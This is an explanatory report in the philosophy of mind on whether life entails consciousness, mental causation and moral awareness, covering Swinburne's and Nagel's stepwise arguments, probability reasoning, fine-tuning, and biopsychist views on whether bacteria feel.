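# Whether complex life entails consciousness, mental causation and moral awareness

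## The four terms and the kinds of entailment between them

Some philosophers of mind treat life, conscious experience, mental states that act on the physical world, and moral awareness as successive steps, each of which needs its own explanation. On that view, a universe could have contained complex organisms that felt nothing, creatures whose feelings had no effects, or creatures that felt and acted but had no idea of right and wrong. Others think that some of the steps follow from earlier ones, for example that anything alive feels, or that a state with no effects could not be a pain.

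A cook lifts an iron pan out of the oven with her bare hand. As a living body, she breaks down food for energy, keeps her temperature steady and will grow new skin over the burn, and a physiologist could describe all of that without mentioning what she feels. She is also in pain. She holds her hand under the cold tap because the burn hurts, so the pain seems to cause her movement. Ten minutes later her son goes to press a hot spoon against his sister's wrist, and she stops him because she judges that it would be wrong to hurt the girl. All four descriptions are true of her, and the question is whether any of them entails the next.

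In this report, a living thing is one that is alive in the physiological sense, meaning that its body maintains itself, grows, adapts and can reproduce, whichever theory of life is right. The philosopher David Chalmers (2003) argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that nothing about life even seems to need explaining beyond these functions. There may be no fact about whether a bacterium or a computer virus is alive, as Chalmers (1996) allows in *The Conscious Mind*. A dog, however, is clearly alive. A complex organism is one with many specialised parts that work together, such as an oak or a beetle. Calling an organism complex does not assume that it has a mind.

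A creature is conscious when there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be in its current state. Thomas Nagel made this phrase famous. It points to experience more than it defines it, since Chalmers thinks no simpler terms exist in which to define experience. People also use "conscious" for the abilities to stay awake, pay attention and report one's own mental states, but here it means only having experiences, such as feeling the pain of a burn, seeing the green of a leaf or smelling bread. Sentience is narrower, because it is the capacity for states that feel good or bad. Seeing a patch of green is an experience but need not be pleasant or unpleasant.

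Mental causation occurs when a mental state makes a difference to physical events. People often describe it in everyday talk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* gives examples such as pain making people wince, fear quickening the heart and embarrassing memories causing a blush. But a pain can come just before a movement without causing it. If one process in a cook's brain both produced the pain and moved her arm, the pain and the movement would occur together every time she burned herself, even though the pain had no effect on the movement.

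Moral awareness is the ability to judge that an act is good, bad or required, which is different from wanting or not wanting to do it. The cook might have stopped her son because crying gets on her nerves, or out of tenderness for her daughter, and neither motive involves a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* counts sympathy and altruism without such judgement only as "proto-morality", though some writers use "morality" more loosely for any kindly feeling or behaviour. The entry also distinguishes morality in the sense of people's making moral judgements from morality in the sense of the norms they ought to follow. Moral awareness belongs to the first sense, so a creature could have it and judge badly, and could have it even if there were no moral truths.

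### Three ways for one stage to follow from another

"She is alive, so she must feel" could mean several things, because "must" and "cannot" come in different strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives many examples. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would break a law of nature. Someone cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

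A entails B a priori when B follows from A by reasoning alone, with no further observation. For example, being a bachelor entails being unmarried. A priori entailment does not require exact definitions, though. The equation 2x² + 3y² = 1 describes an oval about 1.41 units wide and 1.15 high. Nobody has an exact definition of "round" in simpler terms, yet anyone who has the concept and understands the equation can work out that the curve is round, or at least as round as many things people call round. Chalmers thinks that physical facts entail facts about life in the same way. In his view, a being that knew where every particle was at every moment, and had the concept of life, could work out which things fed, grew and reproduced, and so which were alive.

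A metaphysically necessitates B when A cannot possibly hold without B, whether or not anyone could work this out by reasoning. In the standard example, chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because no one could have worked it out just by thinking about the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and seas. Before modern chemistry, that liquid might, for all anyone knew, have been some other compound, which philosophers label XYZ. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1972) that water nonetheless could not have been anything but H2O. People use "water" for the substance actually in their lakes, and they still mean that substance when they talk about how things might have been. A planet with seas of XYZ would therefore have no water, only something that resembled it. The same reasoning applies to gold and its atomic number, 79.

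Conversely, some things that we can know by reasoning alone could have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Gareth Evans, who used the name "Julius" for whoever in fact invented the zip. We then know without any research that Julius, if there was such a person, invented the zip. But Julius could have become a salesperson instead.

Philosophers dispute how much the water case proves. Chalmers grants that the idea of water does not by itself yield H2O, but argues that a perfect reasoner with a complete physical description of the world could deduce what fills the lakes and how it behaves, and hence that water is H2O. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker doubt that even truths about water can be deduced from the physical truths. Many philosophers who think that experience is physical hold that the physical facts necessitate the facts of experience, even though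 a perfect reasoner who knew every physical fact could not deduce them. If Chalmers is right, water is no precedent for this kind of necessity. Howell (2015), in *A Priori vs. A Posteriori Physicalism*, also finds the combination strange, since the physical facts would presumably explain the facts of experience, yet nobody could deduce the one from the other.

In the third, looser relation, A makes B likely, or even certain, but only because of the laws of nature or the workings of evolution. For example, the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of one mole of an ideal gas obey the law pV = KT, where K is a constant, so the volume and temperature determine the pressure. But a universe with a larger K involves no contradiction, and there the same volume and temperature would go with a higher pressure. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an image from Kripke. A god who had put every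 particle of a kangaroo in place would have nothing left to do to make it alive, but one who had fixed only the volume and temperature of a gas would still have to choose K.

Evolutionary predictions are seldom as certain as the gas law. If a large population of bacteria is exposed to an antibiotic, resistance will probably spread because resistant cells leave more descendants, but the right mutation may never occur and the whole population may die. A trait can also evolve without selection favouring it directly. The capacity for moral judgement may be an adaptation or a by-product of a general intelligence that was useful for other reasons; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves both possibilities open.

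Sydney Shoemaker and other necessitarians hold that laws of nature are metaphysically necessary, because a property's causal powers are essential to it. On their view, nobody can conceive of mass that disobeys the law of gravitation, only of a similar property ("schmass") that obeys a different law. This position is highly controversial. If it is correct, the distinction between what laws guarantee and what is metaphysically necessary largely disappears, for minds as well as gases.

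All three relations concern whether B accompanies A, but none explains why. Bennett (2025) gives an example in *Supervenience*. (Supervenience is the pattern in which things cannot differ in one respect without differing in another.) Two and two make four in every possible situation, so they make four in every situation in which Sara wears a black T-shirt, but nobody thinks the sum depends on the shirt. Philosophers now often use "grounding" for the relation missing here, in which B holds because A does. A proof that life necessitates experience would therefore leave open whether organisms feel because they are alive.

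### Non-entailment and improbability

Denying that A entails B means claiming only that at least one possible situation, which may never occur, has A without B. The claim that B is improbable given A is about how things tend to go, and it needs its own evidence.

A thousand tosses of a fair coin could all land heads, so tossing the coin a thousand times does not entail getting a tail. Yet the chance of getting no tails is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, less than 1 in 10³⁰¹. With endless tosses, getting a tail has a probability of one, but it is still not entailed, because an endless run of heads remains possible. Chalmers gives the example of a monkey typing *Hamlet*, which no law of nature prevents.

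Philosophers who deny that experience follows from the physical facts often appeal to a zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience. Even if a zombie is possible, nothing follows about how many organisms on Earth lack experience or whether evolution was likely to produce it. Many of these philosophers think the laws of nature rule zombies out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), almost everyone, including followers of Descartes, accepts some tie between mind and body, and the dispute is over how strong it is.

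A claim of probability also depends on what one holds fixed. Given the volume, the temperature and the actual value of K, the pressure of the gas is certain. If K can vary, the probability of a given pressure is unclear, because there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the values K might have had. "A complex organism would probably be conscious" is ambiguous in the same way. It may be a safe claim about organisms with brains like human ones, given the actual laws connecting brains with experience. If those laws can vary, it is hard to see what could justify assigning a probability.

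### Sufficient conditions and prerequisites

If A entails B, then A is a sufficient condition of B, so whatever has A has B. A prerequisite of B is a necessary condition, so nothing has B without it, but it may be present without B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example that human life requires water and oxygen. A planet could have plenty of both without having people, or even being likely to have them. Someone could therefore hold that only conscious creatures make moral judgements and also that most conscious creatures make none.

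In textbook logic, a necessary condition doesn't have to come before the thing it is a condition of. If being an elephant suffices for having a trunk, then having a trunk is a necessary condition of being an elephant, though no animal gets its trunk first and becomes an elephant afterwards. Likewise, if every living thing is conscious, then consciousness is a necessary condition of life, but it doesn't follow that matter had to become conscious before it could come alive. A stage in a sequence needs a prerequisite in a stronger sense, as opening a locked door without force depends on first using the key. We can infer that the key was used because the door is open, but the door is open because the key was used.

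### Four positions on mind and body

Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, either is physical or follows from the physical with metaphysical necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains it with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots on a grid. Two pictures that match dot for dot can't differ in symmetry. Physicalists think the physical facts determine the mental facts in the same way. They disagree about whether a perfect reasoner could also deduce the mental facts from the physical ones, as one can deduce the symmetry from the dots.

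Dualism is the view that experience is something over and above the physical, tied to it at most by laws of nature. Psychophysical laws are the laws that state which physical states come with which experiences. Substance dualists believe in non-physical things, such as souls. Property dualists believe only that some physical things, including people, have non-physical properties. Necessitation dualism is a hybrid view on which mental facts are distinct from physical facts but necessitated by them. Largely because of this view, many philosophers think physicalism must require more than necessitation.

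According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalism is the view that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is depends on its role in the system, not on its internal makeup. A clock is a clock because it keeps time, whether it has a spring or a quartz crystal inside. Similarly, pain would be whatever state typically results from damage to the body and leads to wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop.

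Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. In 1874, T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epiphenomenalism*, 1999). One route to the view combines dualism with causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Interactionists are dualists who reject that principle and think experiences also affect the body. An epiphenomenalist agrees with them that the cook's burn really hurts, but thinks that a process in her nervous system, not the pain, made her turn on the tap.

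## The stepwise argument in Swinburne and Nagel

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, uses the successive steps as evidence, though not proof, that a God made the universe. At each step he takes the earlier stages as given and asks how likely the next one would be with a God and without one. He calls an argument "C-inductive" if its premises merely raise the probability of its conclusion, as a hundred sightings of black ravens make it more likely that all ravens are black.

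Thomas Nagel, an atheist, goes through a similar sequence in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) and concludes that nature itself tends to produce minds and values. Someone could agree with both men that each step needs its own explanation and still reject both explanations.

### Swinburne's sequence

Swinburne begins with a physical universe that obeys simple laws. He then turns to human bodies, which could evolve only if the laws and starting conditions fell within narrow limits. He thinks they would be unlikely to fall within those limits without a God. Since the right limits only make human bodies possible, he also relies on what he describes as considerable but not unanimous scientific opinion that the actual laws and conditions made human life very likely to evolve somewhere.

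The next step is conscious life. Swinburne calls anything mental that a person can know about in a way nobody else can, which includes beliefs and intentions as well as pains and smells. He denies that these mental events are brain events. He says that a Martian who captured a human being and examined every part of the human's brain could still wonder whether the human felt anything when someone stamped on his toe.

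Swinburne holds that mind and brain affect each other. Tooth decay causes a brain event that causes toothache, while a wish to eat cake and a belief that there is some in the cupboard cause brain events that move the legs. Swinburne puts both directions into a single step. But an epiphenomenalist would accept that brain events cause toothache and deny that the wish moved the legs, so mental causation needs a separate step. Swinburne does say that a God would add mental causation because creatures whose intentions changed nothing would be living in a deceptive world.

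Swinburne also believes in souls. He imagines surgeons moving the two halves of his brain into two other bodies, so that two people wake up and each claims to be him. They cannot both be him, since they are two different people. If the surgeons planned to torture one of them and give the other a pleasant life, Swinburne would want to know which life was his, and he could not work this out even if he knew where every atom went. He concludes that a person has a non-physical part. Someone who rejects this argument could still accept most of the step, because property dualists also have to explain why brains come with experiences.

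Swinburne thinks that all vertebrates probably have a mental life and that ants and beetles do not, so something wholly new appeared at some moment in evolution. His last step is moral awareness, which he distinguishes from the helpful behaviour of many social animals.

### Why Swinburne expects no simple theory of brain and mind

Suppose scientists had a complete list of which brain events cause which mental events, and which mental events cause which brain events. Swinburne puts the number of entries at a trillion or so. He compares the list to a collection of English sentences with their translations but no grammar or dictionary. A reader could look up any sentence in the collection but could not translate a new one. In the same way, the list would not help scientists work out what a new kind of brain event would feel like, or whether a new kind of machine would feel anything.

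Swinburne holds that a scientific theory is likely to be true only if it is fairly simple and explains the data well. A trillion unconnected laws would be extremely complicated, so he would expect them to follow from a few deeper ones, as the rules of chemical combination turned out to follow from atomic theory. But he thinks no such deeper laws could exist for mind and brain.

His reason is that simple physical laws depend on measurement. When two objects with masses m₁ and m₂ collide, the total m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ is the same before and after, where v₁ and v₂ are their velocities. One formula covers every collision because mass and velocity come in amounts. Thoughts and desires don't differ in this way: the thought that Russia is a big country does not contain twice as much of anything as the thought that everyone has a vocation, and no quantity separates a desire for roast beef from a desire for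 chocolate. Swinburne concludes that no general formula could take the measurable features of a brain event and yield a thought or a desire.

Science has often united subjects that looked different, and Swinburne considers whether it might do so again. Physicists found that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. According to Swinburne, they did this by explaining the motion of the molecules and setting aside the feeling of warmth as an effect on observers. They treated colours, sounds and tastes the same way. This method is not available when the feeling itself is what needs explaining. Nagel similarly writes in *The Core of 'Mind and Cosmos'* (2013) that the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century depended on subtracting everything mental from the physical world.

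The argument from measurement is more convincing for thoughts than for sensations. One sound can be louder than another, one pain can be worse than another, and orange lies between red and yellow. A fairly simple law might connect such orderings with quantities in the brain. It would not explain why there is any loudness or pain at all, but it would reduce the number of separate connections between brain and mind that have to be listed.

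Cutter and Crummett also argue for theism in *Psychophysical Harmony*, but they regard Swinburne's claim about the complexity of the basic laws as highly speculative and do not rely on it. In *The argument from souls to God*, Swinburne (2015) again holds that mind and brain require an enormous number of separate laws. He adds that no law could explain why a body has one particular soul and not another, because laws deal with kinds of things, not individuals.

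### What natural selection can explain

People who say that consciousness evolved may be answering any of three questions, and Swinburne thinks natural selection helps with only some of them. It does not explain why any brain state gives rise to experience. Selection removes variants that do badly, but something else has to produce the variants. Chemistry explains how a mutation could lengthen a giraffe's neck, and selection explains why long-necked giraffes survived, but Swinburne thinks no chemistry explains how a change in the brain could produce a feeling. He says that, as far as Darwin's theory goes, evolution could equally have produced robots that felt nothing.

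Another question is why conscious animals survived once they existed. Swinburne finds it hard to see what advantage they would have had over unconscious organisms programmed to react in similar ways, but he allows that there may be one.

In his view, natural selection does explain why brains are wired to the outside world as they are. Suppose a certain brain event causes the belief that there is a table ahead. Something other than a table could have set off that event, but animals wired that way would keep walking into tables. Animals also do better if they feel hungry when they need food, and if trying to move a foot moves the foot and not a hand. A close match between an animal's beliefs and its surroundings is therefore good evidence about its evolutionary history, but it does not help explain why the animal has experiences at all.

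### Nagel's sequence and its critics

Nagel's three stages are consciousness, cognition and value. He uses "cognition" to mean reasoning that goes beyond how things appear, as in logic and mathematics. Thomas (2018), in *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, explains that at each stage Nagel wants both an account of what makes certain physical systems mental and a history of how such systems arose.

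Nagel tentatively explains what consciousness consists of by proposing that all matter has "protopsychic" properties, which amount to experience when matter is organised in the right way. He admits that this does little to explain how consciousness arose. Nobody knows anything about these properties except that they are supposed to add up to consciousness, and, unlike an electron's charge, they have no local effects by which physicists could detect them.

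Nagel thinks reason needs a further explanation because it is not "a mere extension or complication of consciousness". An animal could presumably feel pain and see colours without being able to follow a proof. Swinburne's argument has a similar stage, where he asks why evolution did not stop at the level of the monkeys. Nagel then treats the ability to recognise value as another step. He suggests that some laws of nature may be teleological, meaning that they favour certain outcomes, such as the appearance of conscious and reasoning beings, without a designer.

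Two reviewers of the book question whether the sequence needs any such laws. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in the *London Review of Books*, agrees that materialists struggle to explain how experience feels, but objects to Nagel's doubts about evolution. Nagel asks whether there was enough time for the mutations that complex organisms required, and calls this a problem of probability, but doesn't say how much more time was needed.

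Godfrey-Smith cites biologists' calculations. H. T. Norton showed in a table published in 1915 that a gene with a reproductive advantage of one per cent could become established in about a thousand generations. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a flat patch of light-sensitive skin could evolve into a focusing eye in a few hundred thousand years. Life has existed for perhaps 3.5 billion years. These models are evidence against the idea that complex bodies needed special laws, but they do not cover experience.

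Nagel also argues that if ordinary evolution produced our powers of reasoning, we would have no grounds for trusting them on subjects such as higher mathematics. Godfrey-Smith replies that people can test their reasoning directly, for example by seeing whether the bridges they design stay up. He adds that not every ability needs its own evolutionary history. Reading and writing did not spread through genetic mutations, but they opened up endless possibilities once people had language. Reasoning about abstract subjects might similarly have grown out of more practical abilities. Godfrey-Smith thinks Nagel is asking for reassurance that a true theory need not provide.

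Leiter and Weisberg, in *The Nation*'s *Do You Only Have a Brain?*, agree with Nagel that the other sciences do not reduce to physics, but say that most philosophers already think so. They mainly object to his view that an explanation must show why the event was likely. For example, about one per cent of children born to women over 40 have Down syndrome. They say this fact explains why a particular child has the condition, although nobody could have predicted it.

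The example is less damaging than it looks, because the requirement they quote from Nagel is about types of event, and an event of this type is likely across many births. Among 500 such births, the chance that at least one child will have Down syndrome is over 99 per cent. Still, their general point applies to consciousness if its appearance was a rare event, since an account of its causes might be complete and still give it a low probability.

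### The steps as a chain of probabilities

Let L mean that complex living organisms exist, C that some of them are conscious, M that some of their conscious states affect physical events, and A that some of these creatures have moral awareness. The probability of all four is

P(L) · P(C|L) · P(M|L,C) · P(A|L,C,M)

where the upright bar means "given". P(C|L), for instance, is the probability that some organisms are conscious, given that complex organisms exist. This formula follows from the rules of probability and is correct whatever the truth about minds. The numbers in the table are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

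| Assumption | L | C given L | M given L and C | A given the rest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step uncertain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Complex life entails experience | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Experience and its effects both come free | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Nothing after life comes free, but each step is very likely | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.097 |

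An entailed step has a factor of 1, so it doesn't change the product. But the last row has the highest total, even though none of its steps after life is entailed. To show that a step is improbable, Swinburne or Nagel would have to do more than describe a possible world where it doesn't happen.

Dividing the sequence into more stages does not make the outcome less likely either. If the 0.25 for moral awareness covers both abstract reasoning and moral judgement, each might have a probability of 0.5 given the stages before it, and the product is still 0.25. Nagel's separate stage for reason therefore adds something to explain without lowering the overall probability.

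Many people are unsure whether a step is entailed. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 to the theory that complex life necessarily brings experience, and thinks the chance of experience is only 0.01 if the theory is false. Their overall probability of experience, given complex life, should be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.406. Substantial doubt about dualism can therefore keep this probability well above zero.

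Graham Oppy, in *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*, denies that there is a gap between brain and experience. He is responding to J. P. Moreland, who argues from consciousness to God in much the same way as Swinburne. Oppy says that only a theory's basic ingredients should count against it, not whatever they entail. He thinks that having an experience just is undergoing certain natural processes, mostly in the nervous system, and that zombies are impossible. If he is right, brains and experiences are not two separate things that need a trillion laws to connect them. But he says little in the paper to persuade a dualist that experiences are natural processes.

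Oppy's view would give a probability of 1 to the step from a working human brain to experience, the step that concerns Swinburne. P(C|L) could still be below 1, since a planet's complex organisms might all be plants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only brains can produce experience and that complex life has a 0.5 probability of leading to suitable brains. Oppy would then put P(C|L) at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A dualist who thought that such brains had only a 0.01 chance of producing experience would put it at 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Physicalism removes one source of improbability, but biologists would still have to find out how often evolution produces suitable brains.

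### From improbable steps to God or purpose

A low probability is not in itself evidence for God. What counts is how much more likely the outcome would be if God existed.

Page (2020), in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, illustrates this with stipulated numbers. An agnostic initially gives theism and atheism a probability of 0.5 each, and thinks consciousness has a probability of 0.75 if there is a God and 0.5 if there is not. Given that consciousness exists, the agnostic should then give theism a probability of (0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.6. Page considers this a weak argument, partly because there may be many possible godless universes in which consciousness arises easily. His stronger version holds the actual laws of nature fixed.

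Swinburne puts the probability that a God would create creatures like us, able to choose freely between good and evil, at one half, though he calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. If the probability of reaching all four stages without a God were 0.01, as in the first row of the table, the evidence would favour theism by 50 to 1. At 0.097, as in the last row, the ratio would be only about 5 to 1. Donahue, in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, discusses the objection that no one can tell how likely God would be to design a universe fit for life. The figure of one half is also open to question, because the same doubt arises about how likely God would be to create minds.

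Cutter and Crummett show that the complexity of laws does not by itself favour theism. They imagine physicists discovering that the laws for some "X particle" form an enormous list. Any particular list would be very improbable without a God, but just as improbable with one, unless it led to something more valuable than the alternatives. They note that Oppy makes a similar point in *Arguing about Gods* (2006).

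Swinburne explains why some regular connections would be valuable. People could not act if trying to move a leg sometimes moved an arm and sometimes made them sneeze. But he also says that God might have no reason to pair one brain state with red and another with blue, and might choose by a "mental toss-up". In that case theism makes the actual pairing no more likely than the reverse. Much of the trillion-item list could be like this, which would leave only its useful regularities as evidence for God. Cutter and Crummett base their argument on one such regularity, the fit between experiences and behaviour.

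Oppy adds that theism has drawbacks of its own. Moreland's version requires a supernatural realm as well as the natural one, and two kinds of causation. Oppy cannot see how this makes experience easier to understand, since it is no clearer how a mental process could happen outside space and time than how it could happen in the brain.

Even if the evidence points to some purpose, it may not point to God. Cutter and Crummett accept that their evidence may support Nagel's teleology equally well, and Page leaves Nagel's view out of the comparison because few naturalists hold it. Leiter and Weisberg complain that Nagel never makes clear what a teleological law would be. For example, he mentions principles of self-organisation, which chemists and biologists already study without assuming any purpose. A third possibility is to accept that experience needs its own laws and treat them as basic, as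 Chalmers does, with no purpose behind them.

### Minds without life

Fine-tuning arguments are usually about why the universe permits life. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, objects that a good God would care about minds capable of things like love and friendship, and would have no moral reason to prefer minds made of carbon and cells. If psychophysical laws could have been different, such minds might not need living bodies.

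Sinhababu imagines a universe in which the force that holds atomic nuclei together is less than a quarter as strong as it is here, so hydrogen is the only element. Nothing like a brain could form there, but under different psychophysical laws, protons and electrons could long for one another and fall in love when they formed an atom. Two electrons a prime number of centimetres apart could share their memories. Sinhababu points out that such laws would be more like ordinary physics than the actual psychophysical laws seem to be, because they would apply to single particles and not just to very complicated structures.

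In such a universe, the chain that begins with life would leave out most conscious beings. The probability that conscious beings of any kind exist is P(L) times the probability of consciousness given life, plus P(not L) times the probability of consciousness without life. With the table's first two figures and an invented 0.3 for consciousness without life, this comes to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.32, compared with 0.05 if only living things are counted.

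Theists might answer that electrons could not have minds. Sinhababu argues that theists are in no position to say so, because they believe that God has a mind and no body. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Are the Psychophysical Laws Fine-Tuned?*, replies that this does not follow. Perhaps an infinite mind needs no body but a finite mind needs one of the right kind. It is also unclear that a universe full of thinking electrons would be better than ours. Each hydrogen atom has only one electron, so many electrons would be lonely, and minds made of water pipes might be unable to move or communicate.

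Cavedon-Taylor's reply shows that someone can believe in a bodiless God without accepting that electrons could be in love. The reply helps Swinburne less, because he thinks no deeper theory could explain why one degree of brain complexity produces a soul and a slightly lower degree does not. If the connection is that arbitrary, it is hard to see why it could not have started with electrons.

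## Whether being alive already involves feeling

Swinburne thinks feeling appeared long after life did, since in his view ants and beetles have no mental life. Biopsychists think all living things, including bacteria, are sentient, so evolution never had to produce a feeling creature from ancestors that felt nothing. The biologist Ernst Haeckel introduced the term "biopsychism" in 1892, though he preferred panpsychism, the view that all matter feels.

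The most detailed case for biopsychism uses the enactive account of life, which grew out of work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in the 1970s. Evan Thompson, a philosopher who helped develop this account, says in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022) that he can easily see bacteria as creatures that feel, but he concludes that the account does not prove they do.

### From self-production to sense-making

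A bacterium consists of a membrane with a network of chemical reactions inside it. The reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Maturana and Varela called this kind of organisation autopoiesis, which means self-production. The reactions regenerate the network they belong to and also make the cell a unit distinct from the water around it (self-distinction). The cell constantly replaces its molecules but lasts as long as this organisation does.

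Maturana and Varela thought autopoiesis was enough for life. Later researchers disagreed, because an artificial bubble could keep producing its own membrane without any metabolism inside. Such a bubble would not respond to changes in its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity as a further condition. An adaptive system regulates itself according to whether it is moving toward or away from the conditions in which it would fall apart.

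A bacterium swimming towards sugar is the standard example. It alternates between swimming straight and tumbling at random. As Godfrey-Smith explains in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, *E. coli* has a simple memory that lets it compare the present level of a chemical with the level a few seconds earlier. If the sugar level has risen from 10 units to 12, the cell keeps going, but if it has fallen to 8, the cell tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Because it swims for longer in good directions than in bad ones, it gradually approaches the sugar without detecting where the sugar is.

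The cell's processes are also precarious: they would run down without the network that sustains them. Unlike a pebble, a bacterium has to keep working to stay in one piece, so some events are good for it and others bad. Sugar, for example, is food for the bacterium, and Bogotá points out in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* that the sugar would not have this significance without the bacterium. Enactivists say an organism is "sense-making" when it responds to things as better or worse for itself, and they regard this as the simplest form of cognition.

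It is not obvious that a swimming bacterium keeps track of how well it is doing. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) note in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* that since the 1960s biologists have mostly studied this swimming as independent of metabolism. On that view, receptors steer the cell whether or not it can use what they detect. Natural selection would explain why the receptors respond to sugar, and the individual cell would not be monitoring its own condition. But more recent studies have found many cases in which metabolism does affect the swimming, and Egbert and colleagues built a model of a very simple artificial cell that steers by its metabolism. The enactive description, in which the cell does monitor its own condition, fits these cases better.

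Thompson connects life with sense-making by treating adaptivity as part of being alive. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks of life in terms of metabolism, is less sure that the connection is necessary. He wonders whether a cell in an easy enough environment could survive without sensing anything. Even *Mycoplasma*, parasites that have lost many of their ancestors' genes, adjust their metabolism to outside events. This suggests sensing is very widespread among bacteria, though the first living things may have survived without it.

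### The gap between responding and feeling

To get from here to biopsychism, one has to argue that sense-making involves feeling. One might argue that an organism can treat sugar as good and a toxin as bad only if it is drawn to one and repelled by the other, and that being drawn or repelled feels pleasant or unpleasant. Thompson accepts that living things make sense of their surroundings, but finds no good reason to accept that this involves feeling. People usually feel attracted to some things and put off by others when they pursue goals, but it does not follow that everything with goals has such feelings.

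The idea of responding differently to sugar and toxins does not imply that sugar feels nice, so the response does not entail feeling a priori. Thompson also considers whether feeling might best explain what bacteria do. It would if biologists had to appeal to feeling to explain how bacteria swim. But if receptors and chemical signals are enough to explain how bacteria swim, their swimming gives us no reason to believe that they feel pleasure.

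This test is hard to pass, because a complete account of the nerve signals that pull a burned hand off a pan might not mention pain either, even though the cook is in pain. Thompson admits that he could take the same sceptical attitude towards animals, and that philosophers who believe in zombies take it towards people. His objection therefore removes an argument that bacteria feel, but it does not show that they feel nothing.

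The enactive argument would also attribute feeling too widely. Enactivists believe that an immune system or an insect colony can have the self-sustaining organisation on which sense-making depends. If sense-making were enough for feeling, an ant colony might have feelings of its own, in addition to any its ants have. Thompson says we do not think of colonies or immune systems as sentient individuals. If all organisms are sentient, something other than sense-making must make them so.

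Some biopsychists seem to move from responding to feeling by using words that could mean either. The biologist Lynn Margulis and the writer Dorion Sagan called every cell conscious because it is aware of the world outside it. If "aware" means that the cell responds to chemicals, it may or may not feel anything. If it means that the cell feels something, they have stated their conclusion without arguing for it. Bogotá reports a similar ambiguity among supporters of the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for describing systems that maintain themselves. They often call living systems "sentient", but mean only "responsive to sensory impressions".

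Thompson has another argument, from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas held that even God could not recognise a living thing from physics and chemistry alone. People can recognise one because they are alive themselves and know what that feels like. On this view, we rely on our own feeling of being alive whenever we understand something as an organism, which may justify attributing such a feeling to all organisms.

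Chalmers, who thinks that the physical facts entail the facts about life, would disagree. Even if people get their concept of life from their own feelings, the concept may apply to things that have no feelings. Perhaps nobody could have the ordinary concept of yellow without being able to see, but the concept still applies to bananas, which cannot see. Thompson himself says that Jonas's argument does not settle scientific questions, such as whether a bacterium's sensing is pleasant or unpleasant.

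### The Cellular Basis of Consciousness

The psychologist Arthur Reber and several biologists defend biopsychism without the enactive account. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues say that their Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC) theory starts from the assumption that life and sentience are "coterminous", meaning that all living things are conscious and nothing else is. They also give reasons for this assumption.

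Their main reason is that bacteria, they say, learn associations, form stable memories, find routes, make decisions and sometimes put themselves at risk to help other cells. They find it inconceivable that a cluster of "dumb" genetic mechanisms could produce all this, partly because each ability would have had to evolve separately. They think the whole evolutionary history becomes clearer if the first cells were already sentient.

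It is hard to see how sentience would help. A bacterium that enjoyed sugar would still need to evolve receptors to detect it, a way to record earlier levels chemically and a means of swimming.

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, a reply to Reber's group, also dispute the evidence. They say a few molecular reactions, described by fairly simple equations, account for how a bacterium steers. They find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn associations. Some bacteria do respond to one change as if they expected another, but natural selection can explain this. Where changes in temperature and oxygen often happened together, selection favoured mutations that linked the responses to them, so no individual bacterium had to learn the connection.

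Reber's group also tends to assume that behaviour must be either robotic or conscious. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) object that cells can adjust their physiology in complicated ways without being conscious. Robinson and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they claim that the chemistry of bacterial steering leaves no room for consciousness. They argue that a bacterium makes no choices because its current state determines what it does. But a human brain's current state might also determine what it does, and people are conscious.

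Reber and colleagues ask why plants would be sensitive to anaesthetics if they felt no pain. Thompson agrees that this sensitivity could be good evidence of sentience if anaesthetics always acted specifically on sentience. But according to Robinson and colleagues, anaesthetics act on things such as ion channels, which let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and plant cells have these too. A drug could stop a cell from responding by blocking its channels, even if the cell had never felt anything.

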